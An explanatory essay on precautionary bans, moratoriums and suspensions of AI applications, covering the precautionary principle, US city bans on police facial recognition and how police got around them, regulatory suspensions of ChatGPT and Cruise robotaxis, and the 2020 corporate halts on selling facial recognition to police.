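# Bans and Suspensions of AI Applications, and What They Imply for Frontier Models

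## What counts as a precautionary restriction on AI

A precautionary restriction is a limit that a government, regulator or company places on a technology before anyone has proved it harmful, because the possible harm seems serious enough to act on. In AI, the practice dates mostly from 2019, when San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition, software that identifies or verifies people by comparing images of their faces with stored images. Since then, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for some weeks, California has ordered a fleet of driverless taxis off the road, and companies have held products back from the European Union while regulators asked questions.

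All of these restrictions applied to particular products or uses. It is harder to say whether the same tools exist, or should exist, for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). To answer that, we first need to describe the earlier restrictions and the precautionary principle they are named after.

### The precautionary principle

The principle developed in environmental law. The UN General Assembly recognised it in 1982, in the World Charter for Nature, and governments wrote it into the Rio Declaration ten years later. Under the Rio wording, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This weak form of the principle rules out only that reason for delay, so a government can still decline to act if it thinks a measure is too expensive.

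The strong form is usually traced to a 1998 conference at Wingspread, attended by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe. Their statement calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public. *Precautionary Principles*, an overview of the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives both wordings as standard examples. Under the weak form, a regulator could stop a driverless taxi without waiting for statistics on how often it injures people, while under the strong form the taxi could not operate until its maker had shown that it was safe.

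Part of the motive for the precautionary principle is historical. Regulators long disregarded the dangers of asbestos because they lacked proof that it caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Critics reply that the principle is vague, unscientific and paralysing. The charge of paralysis is especially awkward for anyone who wants to restrict AI, because stopping a system can also do harm. A rule against every uncertain threat may therefore forbid both the system and the ban on it.

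Even philosophers who accept the principle disagree about what it recommends. Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that people could treat with iron acetate, at some cost to the land animals that drink from it. Scientists hold three opinions about whether the treatment would work, and nobody can put probabilities on them. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the choice looks like this:

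| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

The maximin rule is to pick the option with the least bad worst case, which here means doing nothing. The minimax regret rule is to work out how far each option could fall short of the best choice available in the same circumstances, then pick the one with the smallest maximum shortfall, which here means treating the lake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary choice, while other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

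The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin only when four conditions hold: nobody can estimate the likelihoods with any confidence, the decision-makers care relatively little for gains above the minimum they can guarantee, the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Disputes over AI are likely to depend on the second condition. A city may be content to do without facial recognition, but someone who expects driverless cars to save lives will not consider that a small gain.

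### The European Commission's tests

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is non-binding guidance intended to give officials something more usable than a choice between decision rules. Before invoking the principle, an authority must identify potentially harmful effects, evaluate the available science, and find that it leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. The Commission does not require scientific consensus, and decision-makers should take account of a minority scientific view if the people who hold it are credible.

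Six tests then apply to the authority's measure. It should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures already in place. It should also be based on a weighing of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, be open to review as evidence arrives, and specify who has to produce the missing evidence. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, describes the first five as ordinary principles of risk management, so they still apply when an authority acts under uncertainty.

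Proportionality bears most directly on bans. The Commission thought a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. It told authorities to consider less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection, such as reduced exposure, tighter controls or provisional limits, and not to aim for zero risk. But they should count harms that appear only after ten or twenty years, because such risks have to be reduced at the time of exposure.

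Non-discrimination means treating comparable situations alike. A regulator would fail this test if it stopped a foreign chatbot but not a domestic one with the same data practices. Consistency means that a new measure should resemble, in scope and nature, the measures already in force in equivalent areas where the data are complete. Besides economic effects, a cost-benefit assessment can include how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it. Protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations.

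The timing of a review depends on the state of knowledge rather than a fixed schedule. A measure stays in place while the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk too high to impose on society, and research has to continue in the meantime. The Commission took this approach partly from the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets members adopt provisional measures on limited evidence if they seek the missing information and review the measures within a reasonable period.

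The Commission refused to adopt the strong form's general rule that producers must prove their products safe, though it accepted that an authority may place that burden on them in a particular case. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must already demonstrate safety before they sell anything. For most other products, consumers or public authorities must demonstrate the danger. AI products fall into both groups. A driverless taxi in California needs a permit, which puts it in roughly the same position as a medicine, whereas OpenAI launched ChatGPT in Europe without asking anyone's approval.

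The Commission was concerned with the environment and human, animal and plant health. Many of the people who restrict AI worry about wrongful arrest and loss of privacy, which are harder to measure than a toxic dose. Neither the general findings in San Francisco's ordinance nor the grounds California gave for stopping its driverless taxis mention the precautionary principle by name. "Precautionary" describes how these decisions work, and the Commission's tests are a standard for judging them, though American officials had no duty to use those tests.

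### Bans, moratoriums, suspensions and launch delays

Restrictions on AI differ mainly in how they are supposed to end. A ban is a prohibition with no end date. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) amendment, city departments may not obtain, retain, access or use facial recognition, and the amendment sets no standard of accuracy or fairness that would lift the prohibition. Bans can still be repealed or narrowed. Virginia planned to end its prohibition on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). New Orleans overturned its ban the same month, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. San Francisco's ban remains, but voters approved an exemption in 2024 for police drones in vehicle pursuits,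 according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). Meanwhile, Tonski (2026) lists a new ban on biometric surveillance in Syracuse, New York, in March 2026.

A moratorium is a halt, required by law or chosen by a company, that is meant to last until a set date or an event such as the passage of a new law. Some of the companies that stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020 did so through a moratorium. An event is a better end point than a date by the Commission's standard, because a date can arrive before anyone has learned anything new.

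A suspension stops a system already in use until its operator meets stated conditions. These lifting conditions, the things an operator must do or show before it may resume, can shift the burden of proof onto a company that never had to carry it before launch. Within weeks of the Italian suspension OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given users a way to keep their data out of training and added an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). (The GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018.)

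In a launch delay, a company holds a product back from a market because a regulator has asked questions or is expected to act, often without any formal order. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the delay is regulatory or commercial.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The pause was a moratorium by agreement, but it ended much as a suspension does, with Meta resuming in May 2025 with better notices, an easier way to object and new technical safeguards.

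The Meta pause is also unusual because it affected development (training and testing a model inside a company). Most restrictions on AI have applied to deployment (offering a model to users). Italy's order, for example, kept ChatGPT from users in Italy but did not stop OpenAI from training its successors. The Irish regulator did restrict training, both at Meta and at the social network X, which agreed in 2024 to stop using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. But it restricted only one source of data, and the companies could still train on others. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis also covered testing, because Cruise tested its cars on public roads. Regulators can see much less of a frontier model's training, which a company can do entirely inside data centres.

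### Precaution and reaction

A purely precautionary restriction would come before any accident, and a purely reactive one would respond to harm already done. Most of the AI cases are mixtures, in which an incident draws the authority's attention and the authority then justifies its order by the harm that might follow. Even San Francisco's ban, which is close to purely precautionary, followed an incident. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the ordinance to an earlier false arrest, in which police forced a driver to her knees at gunpoint because an automated licence-plate reader had misidentified her car as stolen. City officials took the plate reader's failure as a sign of a wider potential for abuse and banned facial recognition, a different technology.

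The Cruise suspension has the same mixture in a single order. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her as it tried to pull over. CalMatters (2023), whose reporters saw the suspension notices, found that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had based them on this one incident.

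Although a woman had already been injured, the California DMV's reasons for suspending Cruise concerned future harm. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), issued on 24 October, cites an unreasonable risk to the public. In one of the underlying orders, the DMV reasoned that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved. A suspension could protect other people, and the danger extended beyond one car, since Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units with the same software. In that report, Cruise gives an estimate it reached on 26 October, two days after the suspension, that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

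Precaution was only part of the case against Cruise. The California DMV also found that the company had failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the crash, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. A regulator that cannot trust the operator's evidence has a reason to stop the system, whatever the actual risk. The European cases also involved more than precaution, because a data protection authority, the national body that enforces the GDPR, can act on a suspected breach of the regulation without first showing that anyone was harmed.

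### The main cases

The table covers the main restrictions that public authorities imposed or negotiated. The European entries follow the Cross-Border Data Forum's account, which runs to March 2026.

| Date | Trigger | Who acted | What they stopped | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Fear of surveillance abuses, after a licence-plate-reader error years earlier | San Francisco Board of Supervisors | Facial recognition in city departments | In force at the October 2025 audit, with a police drone exemption since 2024 |
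| December 2020 | Concern about racial bias in policing | New Orleans City Council | Police use of facial recognition | Overturned in July 2022 |
| 2021 | Concern about racial bias in policing | Virginia legislature | Local police use of facial recognition | Ended in July 2022 |
| March 2023 | Data breach; doubts about legal basis and age checks | Garante (Italy) | ChatGPT in Italy | Lifted in April 2023; a court annulled the later fine in March 2026, with an appeal possible |
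| October 2023 | Crash of 2 October; undisclosed manoeuvre | California DMV | Cruise's driverless testing and taxi service | Service over: General Motors, Cruise's owner, left the robotaxi business in December 2024 |
| June 2024 | Plan to train on users' public posts | Irish Data Protection Commission, by agreement with Meta | Meta's AI training on EU users' posts | Ended in May 2025 on revised terms |
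| August 2024 | Training on users' public posts | Irish Data Protection Commission, through the High Court | X's use of EU users' posts to train Grok | X agreed to a permanent halt; proceedings closed in September 2024 |
| January 2025 | Failure to engage with GDPR requirements | Garante (Italy) | The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Italy | Still in force in March 2026 |

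## City bans on facial recognition

Most city bans on facial recognition rest only on the council's authority over its own departments. The council forbids the police to buy or use the software but does not restrict the companies that make it. This makes a ban fairly easy to pass, but the software can still be used outside the city's departments, including by police in neighboring towns.

### How San Francisco's ban works

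The San Francisco Board of Supervisors first approved its ban on facial recognition on 14 May 2019. The amended text, *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019), became law a month later without the mayor's signature. It bars city departments from having or using the technology, even in semi-automated form, and from using information obtained from it. Without the second restriction, a detective could ask someone else to run a search and use the results.

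San Francisco's ordinance applies only to city departments. Businesses and residents may still use facial recognition, the city cannot regulate federal agencies, and the ordinance excludes federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. The district attorney and the sheriff are also largely exempt. California law stops cities from obstructing the investigations of these county officers, so either office can exempt a tool by certifying in writing that compliance would interfere with its investigations. In its 2025 audit, the San Francisco Controller's Office counted 26 exempt surveillance technologies at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's, including facial recognition software at both.

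A department that receives a face match by accident does not break the law if it never asked for the match and logs it in its annual surveillance report. An emergency exception allows other surveillance tools to be used for up to seven days when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so this exception probably does not cover facial recognition, though that reading is open to dispute.

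Licence-plate readers, drones and most other surveillance tools fall under something closer to a permit system. A department proposes a written policy, and the supervisors are supposed to approve it only if the benefits outweigh the costs and civil liberties are protected. The supervisors made that judgment about facial recognition in advance, finding that its propensity to endanger civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits".

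San Francisco had to amend its ban within months because, taken literally, the prohibition on obtaining the technology covered any phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), passed that December, lets departments keep a device with built-in face recognition if the function cannot be deleted, is not used, and was not the reason the department bought the device. The same amendment narrowed the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and to information obtained from it. Read strictly, the ban might not cover a search that another agency runs on its own computers. The police have not made that argument. Their spokesman conceded to MacMillan (2024), of the Washington Post, that asking outside agencies for searches had violated the ordinance.

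Enforcement depends on private lawsuits. Someone who thinks a department has broken the law must give the city written notice, and the city then has 30 days to correct the violation. Since the December 2019 amendment, a correction within that time rules out a suit. Otherwise, a person affected by the violation can ask a court for an order against the city, and a winning plaintiff recovers costs and legal fees. The section provides no damages, fines or criminal penalties. This procedure works better for a camera, which the city can take down, than for a face search, which is over before anyone outside the department hears of it and which the city can do little to correct beyond promising not to do it again.

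San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition when the city's supervisors banned it in 2019, although they had run a trial between 2013 and 2017, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. Oakland's police had no software of their own when their city council followed with a ban, ABC7 News' *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech* reported. Both bans were strongly precautionary, since the cities acted before their police had come to depend on the tool.

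### The arguments for and against police use

In a typical search, an officer uploads a "probe image", perhaps a still from a shop's camera. The software compares it with a database that may hold millions of photographs and returns a list of similar faces. The officer then decides which of them, if any, is the suspect. The search can go wrong if a blurred image produces poor matches or if the officer's biases affect the decision.

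Supporters of bans usually begin with the software's errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected in 2019 that the technology disproportionately misidentifies women and people of colour. A federal study that year also found it less accurate on people of colour. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) describes a February 2026 public hearing at which the founder of a local technology organisation said false positives (matches between two different people) were as much as 10 to 100 times more common for Black people in federal tests. By May 2024, the software had played a part in the wrongful arrests of at least seven Americans, six of them Black, according to MacMillan's count of their lawsuits.

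A ratio of 10 or 100 does not measure how often searches go wrong overall, and the count of seven, which is small for a tool that some forces have used for more than a decade, is likely to be too low. Investigators rarely mention face searches in their reports, and in most places prosecutors do not have to tell a defendant about them, because the authorities treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence. In Wisconsin, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for records of 16 cases that Milwaukee's police had picked as examples to show officials how useful the software was. In a handful of those cases, the police reports did not mention facial recognition.

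Police say they want only leads from facial recognition. Milwaukee's police union described it as a tool that cannot justify an arrest without further investigation. That requirement is a real safeguard if the investigation is independent of the match, but a weak one if a detective shows a witness the face the software has just picked out. A defence lawyer who never learns of the search cannot find out which happened.

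The second argument for a ban, made by EFF, is that even if the software were always right, police would be tempted to fly a drone over a protest and identify the crowd. The databases needed for this already exist. A 2016 Georgetown study, cited by Fortune (2019), found that one in two Americans was in a face database open to law enforcement. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) describes an NBC investigation which found that Miami police had used facial recognition to arrest protesters and recorded only that they had identified them by "investigative means". Nobody knows how many people stay away from demonstrations for fear of being identified.

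The two arguments lead to different laws. If misidentification were the only objection, a council could set an accuracy standard and lift the ban once the software met it. But greater accuracy strengthens the objection to tracking. San Francisco's findings cite both racial injustice and continuous government monitoring. The supervisors set no condition for lifting the ban, possibly because no test result would have resolved both concerns.

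Opponents of the bans think councils ignored the benefits. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that facial recognition makes it cheaper and faster to find suspects and missing people, and that comparisons with Chinese state surveillance had little basis. He said San Francisco risked becoming "frozen in time with outdated technology", according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. His organisation wanted oversight and guidance instead of a ban. Milwaukee's police credited the software with helping to identify suspects in shootings and sexual assaults. After rioters broke into the US Capitol in January 2021, the governor of Massachusetts, Charlie Baker, said such events were the reason to keep the tool available.

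Police have the strongest case for facial recognition when they are searching for one suspect from a photograph after a serious crime. The case for a ban is strongest against live cameras that check everyone who walks past. Oakland's police asked their council to ban real-time use but leave them access to a neighbouring county's mugshot database. The council refused and banned both. The compromise would have been hard to enforce, because with enough recorded footage an officer can reconstruct someone's movements across a city afterwards, without any live alert. It would still have been less restrictive than a total ban, and the European Commission's guidance tells authorities to consider less restrictive measures before they impose one.

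### The spread to other cities

Somerville, Massachusetts, and then Oakland and Berkeley followed San Francisco in 2019. A larger wave came after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Austin passed its ban the next month, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. Jackson, Mississippi; Portland, Maine; Pittsburgh; Boston; Madison; and New Orleans acted around the same time, and Minneapolis followed in 2021. A Minneapolis campaigner told Vice, in *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren’t More Cities Banning It?*, that it "would have been a harder argument to make" to the average white resident before that summer. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police use, according to the Security Industry Association, a trade group.

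These bans differ in strength. Madison's council voted 17 to 2 for a ban that let its police use facial recognition in human trafficking cases, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020). In Maine, Portland's councillors first passed their ban without the proposed right to sue, penalties for employees or rule making certain evidence inadmissible, and the ACLU of Maine complained that this removed an essential part of enforcement. Minneapolis was stricter. Its police had used the technology, and the council barred them from accessing it through partner agencies or asking those agencies to run searches, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*.

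In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, banned facial recognition in city government and in places of public accommodation, such as restaurants and shops. Officials had concluded from residents' comments that private businesses were collecting and connecting people's information too. One practical argument for including businesses is that a shop can run a search and then call the police, so a customer faces much the same risk of misidentification whether the shop or the police run the search. Businesses may still use the software where they need it to comply with federal, state or local law.

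Companies resisted this kind of ban because it imposes costs on them, whereas a ban that covers only a city's own police mostly draws opposition from the police. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, and the state's bankers wanted to keep giving the police face matches after robberies.

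### Searches by other agencies

The simplest way for police to get around a ban is to ask a force without one to run the search. The Markup looked at 17 local bans in January 2021 and found that, according to officials, six still allowed police to receive facial recognition results from elsewhere.

| City | Whose face matches the police could still use |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Other government agencies |
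| Boston | Other agencies |
| Alameda, California | Other government agencies, such as the FBI |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Other government agencies and businesses |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Other law enforcement agencies, but not businesses |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | Other agencies and businesses, according to the police chief; neither, according to the ACLU |

Some councillors voted for bans they expected to have little effect. Ricky Burgess supported Pittsburgh's ban under protest, telling colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and that the bill was "simply for window dressing".

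The clause on information in San Francisco's ordinance should have closed this gap. In 2020, however, the city's police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun, and the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center sent back a name it had found with face-matching software. The centre is a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, not a city department, and runs such a search whenever it receives an identification request. The police said they had not asked for the search and that several officers had already recognised the man.

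MacMillan also found that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches in 2020 and 2021, in cases of robbery, assault and stabbing. Most requests went to an intelligence-sharing centre, and one went to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None produced a match. The department said it had not authorised the requests. It faced no consequences from the city, and its spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

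Austin's police did this more often, and with more success. They received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb with a subscription to Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images scraped from websites. In at least six cases between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers explicitly asked for the search, and one Leander officer ran most of them. "That's him! Thank you very much," an Austin officer replied to one set of photographs. Austin's resolution also bans the use of information obtained from facial recognition, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval, so its wording was no weaker than San Francisco's.

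The true totals could be higher. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, says he saw evidence that the police commonly sent "be on the lookout" fliers to other Bay Area forces, which might then run the photographs through facial recognition without being asked. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". If Boudin is right, the practice would exploit the exception for information received by accident, since an officer who sends a flier has not formally requested a face search.

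San Francisco's five requests came to light because the ordinance required the police to report their use of surveillance technology to the supervisors each year, whereas Austin's searches emerged through public records requests and anonymous sources. But San Francisco's Controller's Office found that nobody in city government is responsible for monitoring compliance, and that officials learn of complaints against a department only if the department reports them.

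The remaining remedy is a lawsuit. Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, wrote to the police department in June 2023 alleging that it had violated the ordinance, and sued in 2024. In July 2026 its director, Brian Hofer, said in 48 Hills' *What happened to SF’s privacy culture?* that the group was still "litigating against the city for violating that ban". The case was still open three years after the first letter, which is slow for a remedy meant to stop violations.

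### Repeals and exemptions

Virginia and New Orleans both ended their bans in July 2022, when crime was rising in many American cities.

New Orleans is the more instructive of the two because its police broke even the looser rules that replaced the ban. The council passed the ban a month after reporters revealed that the police were using facial recognition despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance*. The law that replaced it permits limited use in investigations and forbids use as a "surveillance tool". Yet for two years officers secretly received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private network of some 5,000 cameras, the newer of which can recognise faces. An operator puts someone on a watch list, and the system sends an alert when that person passes one of the newer cameras. The alerts played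 a role in dozens of arrests before the Washington Post exposed the practice in 2025.

The police then said that they had paused the arrangement. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reported emails showing officers still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025, about seven months later. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme. He had no records from after that November, so he inferred that the practice continued into 2026. The emails are stronger evidence. When a researcher complained about them, the police department replied that sending such requests was not a "use" of facial recognition.

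A law that permits regulated use of facial recognition needs someone to check compliance just as much as a ban does. In New Orleans, regulated use coexisted with a secret system more intrusive than anything San Francisco's police are known to have tried, although opponents of bans often argue that regulated use would bring the technology into the open. Project NOLA has no contract with the police, and officers communicated with it by phone, text and email, largely outside open-records law.

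San Francisco kept its ban but added exceptions. Under Proposition E, which voters passed on 5 March 2024, the police can use a new surveillance technology for a year before they propose a policy for it, and can keep using it after that unless the supervisors vote it down. In the current San Francisco Administrative Code, the facial recognition ban still overrides the section that contains this one-year trial. EFF (2024), which campaigned against the measure, was therefore too broad in saying that it let police experiment with any surveillance technology without oversight.

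But Proposition E also removed police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance chapter, which contains the ban. The Controller's Office interprets this as letting police use facial recognition on drone video in vehicle pursuits. The same wording seems to exempt the city's fixed cameras too, though the office mentions facial recognition only in connection with drones. If it does exempt them, it allows the use that most worried the ban's supporters.

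### The position in 2026

San Francisco's ban still forbids the police to buy facial recognition software for ordinary investigations or to ask a neighbouring agency to run a mugshot search. The five such requests they have admitted to are all at least five years old. The exemption for drones is serious, but it is narrower than a repeal. 48 Hills, a local news site, therefore went too far when it judged in July 2026 that the ban had been "undercut into ineffectuality".

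Meanwhile, new restrictions have appeared that differ from those of 2020. In Milwaukee, more than 60 residents came to the February hearing and learned that the police had kept using facial recognition while still drafting a policy for it. Within a day, the police chief had promised a directive banning it. His chief of staff called this a voluntary moratorium in an email to other officials, quoted in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026). "Moratorium" is more accurate than "ban" because the halt lasts only until the department finishes its policy. The civilian commission that held the hearing had limited power over the matter because Wisconsin's legislature had worked to strip its authority to make police policy, but Jannene reported that the police acted in the face of a possible directive from it. The halt does not apply to earlier searches, and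 cases involving them were still in the courts in September, according to *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* (Blake, 2026).

Syracuse followed Portland's example in the spring and banned biometric surveillance in most businesses, exempting financial institutions. The unanimous vote came after the grocery chain Wegmans disclosed that it was scanning customers in its New York City stores. Syracuse's own departments are subject only to an executive order that a former mayor issued in 2020. The order is still in effect, but Central Current, a local news outlet, pointed out that a later mayor could undo it with another executive order.

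Tempe, Arizona, banned automated licence-plate readers in October 2026 (De Young, *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*, 2026). Flock Safety is a large supplier of such cameras. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance banned city use of facial recognition but only required plate readers to be used under approved policies. A plate reader's mistake had led to the ordinance and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019), cost the city $500,000 in settlements. In May 2026, a police audit found nearly 300 improper queries of San Francisco's plate-reader database within a year.

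The motive has also shifted. Speakers in Milwaukee and councillors in Syracuse still raised racial bias, but they also talked about federal immigration agents, who have been scanning faces in the street. Cities cannot forbid this, but they can avoid building up data that federal agencies could obtain. Milwaukee's police had been considering an offer from a company called Biometrica to provide facial recognition software in exchange for 2.5 million jail and booking photographs. The moratorium ended their efforts to acquire permanent access to the technology.

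### What the bans prevented

Bans most clearly affect purchasing. A department under a ban has no contract, trained staff or budget for face searches, so its officers have to ask another agency to run them as a favour. That probably reduces the number of searches by a lot, because asking takes extra effort and may leave an email record. The thirteen known searches in Austin over several years seem to have been requested by a few detectives who knew whom to ask. But both cities' figures are minimums, and nobody has published an estimate of how many searches either force would have run without a ban. San Francisco also lacks a useful earlier period for comparison, since its police had stopped their trial two years before the ban.

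The effect of a ban on wrongful arrests is even harder to measure. Only seven cases were publicly known in the whole country by 2024, so the expected number in any one city over five years is well below one, even if the real total is several times larger. We can therefore infer almost nothing about San Francisco's ban from the lack of a recorded case there. We can infer just as little about the ban's effect on crimes that a search might have solved. None of San Francisco's five illicit requests found a match, so the city would have lost no matches if the officers had obeyed the law. Some of Austin's requests did produce suspects, and at least two of the men identified were awaiting trial in 2024.

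American cities without bans on live facial recognition mostly did not use it on their streets either. Tampa tried it in 2001 and gave up after the system failed to identify a single person from the police database. Chicago and Detroit invested in similar technology but, by Stanley's account, never switched it on once they saw how much opposition it would arouse. Before Project NOLA came to light, the ACLU knew of only three small jurisdictions that had installed such cameras, and two of them quickly backed off. Public hostility seems to be a large part of the reason, and the bans may be as much a result of that hostility as a cause of police restraint.

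## The 2020 company halts on facial recognition for police

When a company stops selling facial recognition to police, every force in the country loses a supplier, whereas a city ban removes only one buyer. Three large suppliers announced some version of such a halt in June 2020: IBM on the 8th, Amazon on the 10th and Microsoft on the 11th. The press reported the announcements together, but the companies had promised quite different things.

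### The three promises

IBM made its promise in a letter from its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, to the sponsors of a police reform bill in Congress. According to the copy in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, he wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The withdrawal applied to all customers and had no end date. But Krishna did not define "general purpose" or say that IBM would refuse to work for the police. He asked instead for a national dialogue on "whether and how" American police should use facial recognition.

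Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* is two paragraphs long and does not mention the protests, racial bias or wrongful arrests. Rekognition is the company's image analysis service, which can compare faces. Amazon hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at an online conference that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Smith did not mention federal agencies or police abroad.

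| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Opposition to mass surveillance and racial profiling | Time for Congress to make rules | Need for a law that protects human rights |
| Scope | "General purpose" software, for all customers | Police use of Rekognition | Sales to US police departments |
| Exceptions | Support for existing clients | Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children | None stated |
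| End condition | None | One year | A national law |
| Police business at stake | Not disclosed | Some customers, number not disclosed | None |

Smith said Microsoft had no police customers in the United States, so it gave up no current business. Amazon did have some, since its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders mentions consulting "law enforcement customers" in early 2020. Amazon did not say in its June announcement how many there were or what they paid, and Krishna gave no sales figures for IBM in his letter either. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reports that IBM had reached its decision over several months and had already told its customers. IBM was therefore probably closing a product line it could afford to lose.

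### Why the companies acted in June

The protests after George Floyd's murder explain the timing of these announcements better than they explain the decisions. IBM's decision took months, and Floyd died only two weeks before its letter, so the process must have begun before his death. Krishna named Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor in the letter, and the protests gave IBM an occasion to publicise what it had already decided.

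Only Amazon seems to have changed its plans because of the protests. Early in 2020 it was rewriting its legal terms for police use of Rekognition, which suggests it did not expect to stop that use within months. By 10 June it faced mass protests, a reform bill and a rival's public withdrawal, and there is no way to tell which mattered most.

All three companies already knew the objections to facial recognition. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft had found that IBM's software was wrong almost 35 percent of the time for darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found a similar gap in Amazon's Rekognition. These studies tested whether software could identify a person's gender, not whether it could match a suspect to a mugshot. The ACLU tested matching in 2018, and Rekognition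 wrongly paired 28 members of Congress with mugshots, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon has argued that false positives do not mean the technology is flawed, and that users need to set a sensible threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

Investors had also joined the campaign. On 27 May, two weeks before the halt, Amazon's shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. None of this pressure had stopped Amazon's sales to police before June.

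The ACLU said the threat to civil rights would not disappear during Amazon's one-year halt, and Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called the halt "nothing more than a public relations stunt", according to Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020).

### Waiting for Congress

Amazon and Microsoft were both waiting for a federal law, but the bill then before Congress, which never became law, poorly matched their promises. It would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition, including by banning its use with body cameras, according to Michigan Public (2020). On that description, it would have done little about searches by city police departments, the main customers the companies had in mind.

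In May 2021, with its one-year moratorium on police use of facial recognition nearly over and no federal rules in prospect, Amazon removed the time limit. A spokesperson declined to give more detail, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

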